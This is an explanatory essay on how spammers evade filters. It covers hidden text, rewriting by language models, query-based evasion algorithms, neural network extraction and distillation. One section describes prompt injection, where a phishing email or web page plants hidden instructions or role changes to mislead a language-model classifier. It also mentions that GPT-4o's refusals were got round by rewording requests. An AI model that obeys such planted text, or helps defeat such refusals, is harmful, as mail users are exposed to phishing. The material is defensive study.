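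Google (2023) added the encoding to Gmail's spam classifier to counter look-alike letters, invisible characters and stuffed keywords. The company reported that the spam detection rate rose by 38% over the baseline and that false positives fell by 19.4%, but it did not give the baseline rate. If the 38% is a relative increase, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the comparison, so the figure probably doesn't cover everything that Gmail blocks.

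Such an encoding also loses some of the evidence Graham relied on. If "V1agra" and "Viagra" are encoded as similar lists of numbers, the disguised spelling becomes weaker evidence of spam. The lists are not identical, so a classifier may still learn something from the difference. This loss is worth accepting for a new disguise, because a filter that only recognizes whole words would have no evidence about it.

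### Text that the recipient cannot see

Spammers also use characters that take up no space on the screen. *Too salty to handle*, a report by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes emails with such characters between the letters of a brand name. The recipient sees the name intact, but a program that splits the email's source into words may not find the name.

The same report describes whole sentences that the layout instructions make invisible. Hiding the padding removes its main drawback, because the recipient no longer has to read past it to reach the offer. Hidden text can also mislead a filter indirectly. One phishing email (a message that impersonates a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money) displayed English text but contained hidden French words. These confused the component of Microsoft's mail service that identifies the language, which could cause errors in any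 filter that relies on its output.

Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. It counted only messages that customers had reclassified, over about a month in the summer of 2025, so the sample isn't representative of all email. Legitimate senders also hide content, for example to include separate layouts for phones and computers, so a filter can't simply block every message with hidden text. Talos recommends detecting hidden text and removing it before passing the message to the rest of the filter. Computerworld had reported the same lesson from Graham-Cumming's talk, when spammers usually hid text by making it white on a white background.

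### Rewriting by language models

Graham thought only rewriting was likely to keep bad words out of a spam. But he doubted that anyone could advertise a mortgage without "refinance" (spam probability .9612), "lenders" (.9862) or "mortgage" (.9995), and any euphemism would have to differ from those that earlier mortgage spammers had used. Spam writers were also less capable than the programmers who supplied their software. The software could insert or misspell words, but it could not rewrite a message in less suspicious language, which Graham wrote "would take AI."

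Spammers now use AI to write much of their spam. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study by the email security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They trained detectors for text written by language models and checked them on mail from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, the detectors attributed 51% of spam to language models, but only 14% of targeted emails that try to get an organisation to make a payment.

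In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) tested whether rewriting gets spam past SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the messages from SpamAssassin's public spam collection that the filter had caught. They did this once with the original headers, apart from anonymised addresses and a new date, and once with only a few basic headers such as the sender and subject. For comparison, they replaced more than 750 suspicious words and phrases with milder ones from a fixed list.

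| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before any change | 904 of 2,361 (38.3%) | 1,902 of 2,091 (91.0%) |
| Caught before, missed after replacement from the list | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |
| Caught before, missed after rewriting by the model | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

As Graham had expected, replacing individual words failed and real rewriting did better. But the 73.7% overstates the effect, because it applies only to the few messages that the filter could still catch without most of their headers. Among all the messages with minimal headers, rewriting raised the share missed from 91.0% to 95.8%. With the original headers, the share rose from 38.3% to about 43%, counting the messages that were not rewritten as still caught. The headers evidently mattered more to this filter than the wording did.

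The test is also limited as evidence about Graham's claim. The spam was almost 20 years old, and Josten and Weis used SpamAssassin's default settings. They describe no training on sorted mail, so the results may reflect the filter's fixed rules more than any learned word weights.

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared several filters, including three they trained themselves. GPT-4o rewrote the subject and body of 600 phishing emails and left the sender unchanged. It did this once from instructions alone and once with three examples of rewritten messages. The table shows how many of the 600 each filter missed.

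| Filter | Original | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| Maximum entropy | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 67 | 179 |

Rewriting the messages lowered Gmail's detection rate from 98.2% to 80.5% and naive Bayes's from 94.5% to 69.7%. The original messages contained words such as "urgent" and "large payment". The rewritten ones used phrases such as "account update", which are common in legitimate mail, so they do little to raise a linear filter's score. Similarly, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that the text of model-written phishing was more similar to legitimate mail than that of older phishing.

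Language models used as filters also did worse on rewritten mail. In a test by Afane and colleagues with 400 phishing emails, GPT-4o missed 5 of the originals and 47 of the versions rewritten with examples. Gemini 1.5 missed 11 originals and 124 rewritten versions. Llama 3 classified one rewritten storage warning as genuine because the email offered a link "without creating a sense of urgency", so the model too relied on a cue that is easy to remove. These models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites several benchmarks in which general-purpose models matched or beat smaller models trained specifically to detect spam and phishing.

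Filters can also learn to treat signs of rewriting as evidence of spam. When Afane and colleagues added rewritten messages to the training data, the support vector machine reached 94.4% accuracy on rewritten mail, and the two other linear filters also improved by more than 10%. This is encouraging, but language models wrote the added training messages too, and spammers may use a different model or style.

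Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten detectors, without retraining them, on phishing messages that several language models wrote from the same prompts. SecureNet, the detector that had done best on human-written phishing, caught only 7.4% of the messages from DeepSeek's model, while another detector caught 87.8%. In a separate test, the researchers compared three methods of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages, and the detection rates again differed significantly. After rewriting by the freest method, the messages that got past the two detectors they examined most closely contained fewer explicit signs of urgency, and far fewer mentions of logging in or submitting information, than the messages that were caught.

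Nine of the ten detectors did worse on model-written mail than on human-written mail. SecureNet's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two kinds of mail came from different collections, so Chen and colleagues could not attribute the whole drop to the language models. Some of it was to be expected, though, because they found that persuasive language distinguished phishing from legitimate mail when people had written both, but that this difference largely disappeared when models had. A filter can't treat the style of a language model as a sign of spam if legitimate senders use the same models.

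### What rewriting does not change

Language models can now rewrite messages cheaply, so the labour that Graham thought would hold spammers back is no longer much of an obstacle. Josten and Weis paid about 0.17 cents per email, so a million different versions of a message would cost $1,700. Some models refuse such requests, and GPT-4o refused nearly 95% of those that Josten and Weis had first sent to GPT-3.5. But Afane and colleagues got GPT-4o to rewrite phishing emails by giving it different instructions, and spammers can also run an open model on their own computers.

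A reworded spam message still has to persuade someone. Graham hoped that neutral language would ruin the spam business, because the people who respond to spam might do nothing unless it told them to "ACT NOW!" Barracuda and its partners found that model-written attack emails conveyed about as much urgency as human-written ones, which gives his idea some indirect support. Leaving out the urgency would be easy and would help emails get past filters, so perhaps spammers keep it because it works. Another explanation is that calmer messages got past Barracuda's filters and are missing from the data, since the study covered only malicious emails that Barracuda had detected.

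A field experiment gives less reason for optimism. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university. The click rate for generic emails was 3.9%, with little difference between those written by a person and those written by a model. The rate was 10.0% when a model tailored each email to public information about the recipient, at a cost of about 3 cents per email, and 24.2% when people personalised the emails by hand. The experiment measured clicks on deceptive messages, and selling pills or mortgages may be harder. Still, it gave no sign that model-written text puts recipients off.

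Spammers also need a way for recipients to respond. About 95% of the spam that Graham received contained a link, and he thought filters should concentrate on links because they were the hardest part for spammers to change. He was already seeing what he called "spam of the future", a line or two of ordinary text followed by a web address. Such messages made up most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter missed. They contain almost nothing for a word filter to score, and spammers can write them without a language model.

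Graham suggested that a filter could visit the linked site and score its text, as one developer was already doing in borderline cases, or check a shared list of sites that spam had recently advertised. The list is useful against rewritten mail because a million different texts may still point to the same site. A spammer can register more domains, but that takes money and effort, so the attacker that Czybik and colleagues modelled reused domains across victims.

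Changing the words of a message also leaves its headers for a filter to check. Graham thought in 2003 that the headers alone would catch most spam. Josten and Weis's results fit this, since SpamAssassin missed far more spam once most of the headers were removed. A language model can't give a new sending server a history of legitimate mail. Spammers can take over an account that already has such a history, but that is a different kind of attack from changing the words.

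### Messages addressed to the filter

If the filter is a language model, a spammer can try to influence how it interprets the message. Cisco Talos gave the full source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, which labelled it "Request Action". After the researchers added a little hidden text, the model labelled it "Schedule Meeting". The hidden text acted as false evidence, much as innocent words do with a linear filter.

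An attacker can also include instructions to a language model in the message, a technique known as prompt injection. The model receives both its task and the message as text, so it may follow instructions in the message. A linear filter isn't vulnerable to this because it adds up weights regardless of what words the message contains.

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested instructions meant to mislead AI systems that inspect suspected phishing websites. The attacker controls everything on such a site, so a filter that follows links, as Graham proposed, gives the attacker another place to put misleading text. Some instructions presented the site as harmless, for instance as a training exercise. Others tried to give the model a different role or make it refuse to answer. An attacker may not need a favourable verdict, because a reply in the wrong format may cause the program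 that acts on it to fail.

These instructions are in parts of the page that the browser doesn't display or that people rarely look at, so visitors don't notice them. Koide and colleagues found that even state-of-the-art models were vulnerable, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. Removing invisible text only partly helps, because instructions can also appear in a web address or in small print.

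The defence by Koide and colleagues marks off the site's content with unpredictable labels and instructs the model to treat it as evidence, never as instructions. It can also look up the genuine web addresses of the brand the site appears to represent, so that the model doesn't have to rely on the site's own content. It rejects answers in the wrong format. The defence lowered the success rate of the attacks with several models, but Koide and colleagues do not claim that it makes a model immune.

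Graham's argument about disguises may also apply to prompt injection. Legitimate mail rarely contains instructions to a spam filter, so a separate classifier could learn to treat them as strong evidence of spam. It would have to allow for legitimate mail about prompt injection, just as Graham's filter had to allow for legitimate mail about Viagra.

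## Finding the cheapest evasion by querying the filter

Adding, disguising or deleting words can make a spam message a worse advertisement, so the spammer wants to change as little as possible. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how close to the smallest possible change an attacker can get by sending test messages and seeing which ones arrive. Their First-N and Best-N algorithms compile padding that works for any spam, but here the attacker wants the smallest change that gets one particular message through. Dalvi and colleagues had already calculated such changes, but they assumed that the attacker knows the filter perfectly.

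### The attack cost and its minimum

The definitions start from an ideal message xᵃ, the version that would sell best if there were no filter. The attack cost of any other message x depends on how far it departs from the ideal:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Each aᵢ is a positive number, the amount that changing feature i by one unit adds to the attack cost. Removing the product's name would probably add more than removing most other words. If the features record only whether a word occurs and every aᵢ is 1, the attack cost is the number of words added or removed. Lowd and Meek call this a uniform cost.

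The minimum cost is the lowest attack cost among messages that the filter delivers. For the toy filter, with "Refinance cheap click" as the ideal message and a uniform cost, it is 3. The two most effective changes, deleting "refinance" and adding "seminar", lower the score by 5.3, just short of the 5.4 needed for delivery, so a third is needed.

The attacker knows the features and the cost of changing each one, but not the filter's weights. They have one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and they can send a membership query for any combination of features. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if one algorithm can find a minimum-cost message against every filter in the class, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting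 messages. With n features, for example, n² queries would be acceptable but 2ⁿ would not. A weaker version requires only a message that costs at most k times the minimum. Both versions limit the number of queries but not the attacker's computing time.

The attacker needs to find only one good message and doesn't have to know how the filter classifies most of the others. Standard learning theory instead asks for a copy of the filter that agrees with the original on most messages from some distribution. If all messages were equally useful to the spammer, no queries would be necessary, because the legitimate message they already have would do. An attacker who has learned the filter exactly also needs no further queries, regardless of how useful each message is to them.

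Filters vary greatly in how hard they are to reverse-engineer. Suppose a handwritten rule blocks any message that contains "click" and "free" but not "attached". Starting from a blocked message, the attacker changes one feature at a time and then changes it back. The filter delivers the message only when the changed feature is part of the rule, so one query per feature reveals the whole rule. Now suppose a filter delivers only two messages, and the attacker knows the less desirable one. Querying any other blocked message rules out only that message, so with 500 features the attacker may have to try almost 2⁵⁰⁰ messages to find the better one.

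### Measuring weights on a continuous scale

For linear filters, Lowd and Meek first assumed that each feature can take any real value. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Find a witness, a pair of messages that differ in a single feature f and lie on either side of the threshold. The search works as in a good word attack and takes at most n queries. The pair proves that the weight of f is not zero and shows whether it is positive or negative.
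2. Set the scale. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no decision, so the attacker can call the weight of f either 1 or −1. A binary search on the value of f finds a delivered message almost exactly at the threshold. Moving f by one more unit in the innocent direction gives a delivered message with a gap of about 1.
3. Measure the other weights. From this message, change feature i further and further until the filter blocks the result, then narrow down the exact point by binary search. If it lies at distance t, the size of the weight is about 1/t. If even a very large change in either direction makes no difference, treat the weight as zero.
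4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, until the filter delivers the message.

Changing one feature is enough because both the score and the attack cost are simple sums. Changing feature i lowers the score by |wᵢ|/aᵢ per unit of cost, however much the attacker has already changed. An attacker who changes any feature other than the one with the highest ratio could therefore lower the score more, at the same cost, by changing that one instead.

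Suppose the toy filter multiplied each word's weight by its count, which could be fractional. If every change cost 1 per unit, the best feature would be "refinance", with a ratio of 2.8. But the attacker would have to reduce its count by 1.93, to below zero. The theory allows a negative count, which no real message can have. If changing "refinance" cost 2 per unit, its ratio would fall to 1.4 and "seminar" would be best at 2.5. The attacker would then add "seminar" 5.4 / 2.5 = 2.16 times, or in practice three times.

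The measured weights are slightly wrong, so the attacker may pick a feature that is not quite the best. Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting cost is still at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε > 0 the attacker chooses. Greater accuracy takes few extra queries because each extra step of a binary search halves the remaining error.

### Deciding whether a word matters

Most spam filters record only whether a word occurs, so an attacker can't increase a feature gradually to measure its weight. They can still look for a witness, which is a pair of messages that differ only in one word and that the filter classifies differently. A word with a tiny weight may have no witness, because no message is close enough to the threshold for that word to change the filter's decision, and the attacker can ignore any word without one.

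Lowd and Meek showed that deciding whether a given word has a witness is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check (here it takes two queries), but nobody knows a method that finds a solution quickly in every case.

To prove that finding one is hard, they started from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any of a given set of integers add up to exactly a target t. They turned it into a linear filter with one word for each integer, using the integers as weights and t as the threshold. They then added one more word with a weight between 0 and 1, such as 0.5.

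This extra word can push a message over the threshold t only if the message scores exactly t without it, because all the other weights are integers. The word therefore has a witness only if some of the integers add up to t. With the integers 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 8, it has one, because 3 + 5 = 8. With a target of 10, no combination works, so the word never changes how a message is classified.

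The problem is just as hard for an attacker who can read every weight. However, the proof applies only to the worst case. Subset sum is easy when the integers are small, so the hard cases need weights with many digits.

### Dropping changes and swapping two for one

Fortunately for the attacker, they don't need to know which words matter. Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm for word features with a uniform cost that starts from the delivered message and treats every difference from the ideal message as a change. It then repeats two steps:

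1. Undo any single change if the filter still delivers the message without it.
2. Replace any two changes with one new change if the filter still delivers the result.

Each successful step lowers the attack cost by one. The algorithm stops when neither step works, and the cost is then at most twice the minimum.

To see why, define a change's effect as the amount by which it lowers the score. Let G be the ideal message's gap and m the minimum number of changes, and suppose the algorithm stopped with more than 2m changes. For simplicity, assume none of these changes belong to the solution with m changes.

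The m changes in the cheapest solution have a combined effect of at least G, so at least one of them has an effect of G/m or more. The algorithm can't undo any of its own changes, so leaving out any one of them brings the combined effect of the rest below G. At least 2m changes then remain, and 2m of them can be grouped into m pairs. Together the pairs have an effect below G, so at least one pair has an effect below G/m. Replacing that pair with the strong change from the cheapest solution can't raise the score, so the filter would still deliver the message. The algorithm would have found this swap, so it could not have stopped. If the two solutions share changes, the same argument works for the changes they don't share.

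In the toy filter example, the ideal message is "Refinance cheap click", and the search starts from the legitimate message "click attached Monday", which scores −0.4. The legitimate message leaves out "refinance" and "cheap" and adds "attached" and "Monday". Undoing any one of these four changes gets the message blocked.

The algorithm therefore tries swaps. It can put "cheap" back, remove "attached" and add "seminar", which gives "cheap click Monday seminar". This message again scores −0.4 and has an attack cost of 3. No further step works, and 3 is the minimum.

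The message no longer contains "refinance", a word the mortgage advertisement needs. Under a uniform cost, changing that word costs the same as changing any other, and Lowd and Meek proved their guarantee for word features only with uniform costs. The spammer can keep the word by forbidding the algorithm to change the pitch. The starting message also affects the result. From "seminar thesis attached Monday", an algorithm that tries to restore the pitch first can put back all three of its words and then remove "Monday". It stops with "seminar", "thesis" and "attached" added to the complete pitch, which also costs 3.

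### The test on spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters set up like the Hotmail filters in their study of good word attacks. The simulated attacker could change only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 dictionary words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 dictionary words chosen at random.

Trying every possible swap with 23,000 words would take far too many queries. Lowd and Meek used two shortcuts that preserve the guarantee. The algorithm skips changes that have already proved too weak, since they can never become useful later. It also groups the current changes into pairs and tests only those pairs, because at least one pair must be no better than average.

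They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each filter and list, each time starting from one spam and one legitimate message. They measured the size of each attack by the number of words added or disguised.

| Filter and word list | Words changed: median (maximum) | Median cost relative to minimum | Queries: median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 (723) | 1.136 | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
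| Naive Bayes, frequent words | 34 (761) | 1.105 | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 (759) | 1.120 | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 (49) | 1.167 | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Maximum entropy, frequent words | 12 (72) | 1.108 | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 (64) | 1.158 | 9,000 (78,000) |

In every setting, more than half of the runs in the table came within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded 1.5 times the minimum. This is much better than the guarantee of twice the minimum. The short lists cut the number of queries by about nine tenths and made the disguise only moderately longer. Random words worked about as well as frequent ones, so a spammer wouldn't have to choose the list carefully.

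The table leaves out the runs that failed at the first step. The algorithm found no witness in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because the attacker could change only the body of the message and other features sometimes determined the classification. If these runs count as failures, a typical maximum entropy setting came within 17% of the minimum in a little over a third of all runs. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually recover by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

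The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. With the full dictionary, disguising one spam from the naive Bayes filter took a median of 261,000 test messages, while Best-N needed about 62,000 to produce a list that works for many spams. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and acknowledged that someone who knew about spam could use far fewer queries.

### What the attacker has to assume

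The theory assumes three advantages that a real spammer may not have: the attacker knows the features, the filter always gives the same answer to the same message, and the filter doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek raised all three as open questions, and Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues examined them further in *Classifier Evasion*.

Knowing the features includes being able to write a message with any combination of them. But some combinations may correspond to no possible email, and many different emails can produce the same list of words. In the Hotmail test, the attacker knew fewer than a tenth of the features and usually succeeded anyway, but the runs without a witness show that the attack can fail when the unknown features dominate.

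A defender could randomise a filter's answers. Each query would then reveal less, which should make evasion harder, but Nelson and colleagues pointed out that nobody had proved that evasion would take more queries. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an analysis in which the defender's best policy tended to be either to randomise uniformly, ignoring ordinary accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

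Choosing at random among several classifiers isn't necessarily safe either. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) found that existing attacks were poorly suited to such mixtures, which may have made the mixtures look more robust than they were. Their attack has theoretical guarantees for mixtures of binary linear classifiers.

The third assumption is the least realistic for an attack that needs 261,000 queries, since a filter may retrain several times before the attacker finishes. If the filter retrains with all the attacker's test messages labeled as spam, it may block the final version too. But many of those messages resemble legitimate mail, and Nelson and colleagues noted that retraining on them can poison the filter.

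The attacker may also have more information than the theory assumes. If a linear filter reveals its score as well as its decision, the attacker doesn't need witnesses or binary searches. With n features, n + 1 well-chosen queries (eight messages for the toy filter) give enough equations to calculate every weight and the constant.

### Evasion without learning the boundary

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for continuous features measures every weight, and so learns nearly the whole filter, before it makes the one change it needs. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to learn that much about the filter. Their method also works for many nonlinear filters.

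They assumed that either the blocked messages or the delivered messages form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. With a linear filter, both regions are convex. A filter that blocks a message only when several linear scores are all too high has a convex blocked region, and one that delivers only messages within a certain distance of typical legitimate mail has a convex delivered region.

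Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attack cost is the weighted sum that Lowd and Meek used. The messages that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal message. In n dimensions the diamond has 2n corners, each of which differs from the ideal message in just one feature. If the filter blocks all the corners, convexity implies that it blocks everything between them, so the minimum cost is more than C. If it delivers any corner, the minimum is at most C. The attacker tests the corners, adjusts C by binary search, and finds a message that changes a single feature and costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

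If the binary search takes L steps, this needs at most about L × 2n queries. Nelson and colleagues reduced the number to the order of L + √L × n by ruling out many directions early. No method can do better than the order of L + n in the worst case, so little further improvement is possible. By contrast, learning the boundary of an arbitrary convex region can take exponentially many queries in the number of features. For linear filters, evasion is about as hard as learning the boundary.

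When the delivered region is convex instead, the cheapest message may not be at a corner of the diamond. Nelson and colleagues used a random walk to sample delivered messages and repeatedly cut away the more expensive part of the region. This takes on the order of n⁵ queries for n features. The method is efficient by the formal definition because that number is polynomial, but 1,000 features would require about 10¹⁵ queries, which any email service would notice.

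How the attacker measures cost also matters a great deal. If the cost is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal message, the set of equally cheap messages is a ball, and a few corners no longer enclose it. For a convex blocked region, Nelson and colleagues proved that any algorithm that guarantees a cost within a factor of 1 + ε needs, in the worst case, at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((n − 2)/2)

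queries. To guarantee at most twice the minimum cost, that means about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than 10⁶² with 1,000. A particular filter may be much easier than this. If it is linear, the attacker can measure the weights and calculate the nearest delivered message directly.

These results assume continuous features, so they don't replace the drop-and-swap algorithm for words. Nelson and colleagues also warned that testing variations of the intended spam makes the attacker's purpose easier to guess.

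### Extracting neural networks

An attacker can use the same kind of queries to copy a whole model. In a common type of neural network, each neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on the result only if it is positive. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear filter and the boundary between two labels is flat. The boundary can bend where a neuron switches, and these bends reveal information about the network's weights.

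Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, described how to recover a neural network's weights from its labels alone with polynomially many queries. Most earlier attacks had needed the network's exact numerical outputs. Carlini and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a network that classified small photographs.

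Two later papers qualify this result. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) points out that some neurons are almost always on. An attacker may need exponentially many queries in the network's depth to see one switch off, so the paper proposes recovering that neuron's weights from the next layer instead. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) notes that for trained networks, Carlini and colleagues had carried out one step with direct access to the network's internals.

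Ito and colleagues then extracted the whole network using only queries. Their attack begins much like the 2005 method for continuous features. A binary search between two inputs with different labels finds a point on the boundary, and separate searches along each input dimension measure the direction the boundary faces. The attack then follows the boundary until it bends. The attack needed between about 5 billion and 106 billion queries for networks with roughly 14,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs, though these were noise rather than real images.

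That is a huge number of queries for very small networks. The attack also assumes the attacker knows the network's structure and can submit any numbers as input, which isn't possible if the input has to be an email. However, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that speeds up the extraction by several orders of magnitude, partly by simplifying the calculations that sort boundary points by neuron.

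A company can copy a large language model without recovering its weights by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. Each answer is a whole text, so it contains far more information than a spam filter's yes or no. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based companies had run such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

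Limiting what attackers can collect seems to help. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that new defences had reduced the data attackers collected by about 90% to 99%.

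## A filter that anticipates the spammer's best reply

If a spammer always picks the disguise that takes the least effort, someone who knows the filter's weights and how much effort each change takes can calculate what a given spam will look like once disguised, and can adjust the filter to catch that version. Dalvi and colleagues built such a filter in 2004, a year before Lowd and Meek studied attackers who have to learn about a filter by querying it. In *Wild Patterns*, a 2017 review of the field, Biggio and Roli call the 2004 work the first on adversarial machine learning that they know of.

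Dalvi and colleagues start with an ordinary naive Bayes filter trained on undisguised mail. They work out the spammer's best reply to that filter, then the best filter against that reply, and stop there. Ideally they would have looked for an equilibrium, as later researchers did, in which neither side wants to change its strategy. But there are far too many possible filters to search. Even the toy filter's seven words allow 128 different messages, and because a filter can block or deliver each one, there are 2¹²⁸ possible filters.

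### What each side gains and pays

The spammer can turn a spam message x into another message A(x), but cannot alter legitimate mail. Both sides try to maximise an average over all messages:

filter's utility = value of the decision − cost of measuring the features used

spammer's utility = value of the decision − cost of the changes made

The value of a decision depends on whether the message is spam and whether the filter blocks it. Dalvi and colleagues used these numbers in their experiments:

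| | Value to the filter | Value to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 20 |
| Legitimate message delivered | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate message blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The attack cost of a disguise is again the sum of the costs of its changes. Because a delivered spam is worth 20, the spammer will not use a disguise that costs more than that. This limit represents the point at which the message no longer sells the product.

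Measuring feature i reduces the filter's utility by Vᵢ, so a feature is worth using only if it otherwise raises expected utility by more than that. Finding the best set of features could require trying every combination, so Dalvi and colleagues repeatedly add whichever feature helps most. Checking whether an email contains a word takes almost no effort, so their spam experiments did not test the role of Vᵢ. It would matter more in counter-terrorism, where measuring a feature can require many staff and expensive equipment, and can intrude on people's privacy.

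The values in the table also set the threshold, as λ did for Androutsopoulos and colleagues. At the lowest penalty, blocking a legitimate message instead of delivering it loses 11, and delivering a spam instead of blocking it loses 2, so λ is 5.5 and the threshold is about 1.7. The two higher penalties raise the threshold to about 3.9 and 6.2.

### The cheapest disguise as a knapsack problem

Suppose that naive Bayes blocks a spam message, so its gap is positive. For each change i that the spammer could make, let gᵢ be the gain, meaning the amount by which the change lowers the score, and let cᵢ be its cost. Let δᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. The spammer's problem is then to

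minimise Σ cᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. If a feature can take more than two values, each possible new value gets its own δ, and at most one δ per feature may be 1. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it if its cost is less than 20 and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

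When every change costs the same, the spammer can simply make the changes with the largest gains first. Unequal costs make this harder. Suppose the gap is 3 and three changes are available:

| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

A spammer who always takes the best ratio first will choose A, find that it is not enough, and add B, for a total cost of 6. Choosing C alone costs only 5. Taking the best ratio first fails here because A and B together gain 4, one unit more than the spammer needs.

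This is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks what to pack to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the spammer starts with all three useful changes, which together gain 7 and cost 11, and then decides which to leave out. The spammer needs a gain of only 3, so can leave out changes with a combined gain of up to 4, and wants to save as much as possible. Leaving out A and B gives up exactly 4 and saves 6, so only C remains.

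Like subset sum, the knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. Dalvi and colleagues avoid such cases by rounding the gains to multiples of a small unit. They can then use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and builds the full solution from their stored answers.

Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w using only the first i changes. If w is zero or less, the cost is 0. Otherwise the spammer either skips change i or makes it, so

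F(i, w) = the smaller of F(i − 1, w) and cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − gᵢ)

For the three changes above, the calculation fills in this table row by row:

| Changes available | Lower score by 1 | Lower score by 2 | Lower score by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| A | 3 | 3 | impossible |
| A, B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 5 |

For the last entry, the choice is between skipping C, which leaves the earlier answer of 6, and making it, which costs 5 and leaves no further gain needed. For the toy filter, with a gap of 5.4 and a rounding unit of 0.1, the table would need only 54 columns and seven rows, one for each word. A smaller unit gives a more accurate answer but a larger table.

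Sometimes the spammer can skip the table. If the best available change lowers the score by 2.5 per unit of cost, 20 units can lower it by at most 50. If the gap is larger than that, the spammer should send the message unchanged.

### What the filter should expect to see

Once the spammer's reply is known, most of the quantities in the naive Bayes formula stay the same. The spammer doesn't change how much spam there is or what legitimate mail looks like. The only thing that changes is the probability of seeing a particular message x′ given that it is spam. That message may now have started out as something else, so its probability becomes a sum over every possible original:

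P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unchanged, either because naive Bayes already delivers it or because disguising it would not be worthwhile. The "aware" filter replaces the ordinary probability with P_A and otherwise decides as before.

Naive Bayes gives the padded toy message, "Refinance cheap click" followed by "seminar thesis attached", a score of −0.1. For a spammer who can only add words, this is the disguise that takes the fewest additions, whether the original was the bare sales pitch or already contained one or two of the three innocent words. A spammer who happened to write all three would have no reason to change anything. The eight possible originals cover every combination of the three words, so their probabilities add up to the probability of the rest of the message, regardless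 of which of the three words appear.

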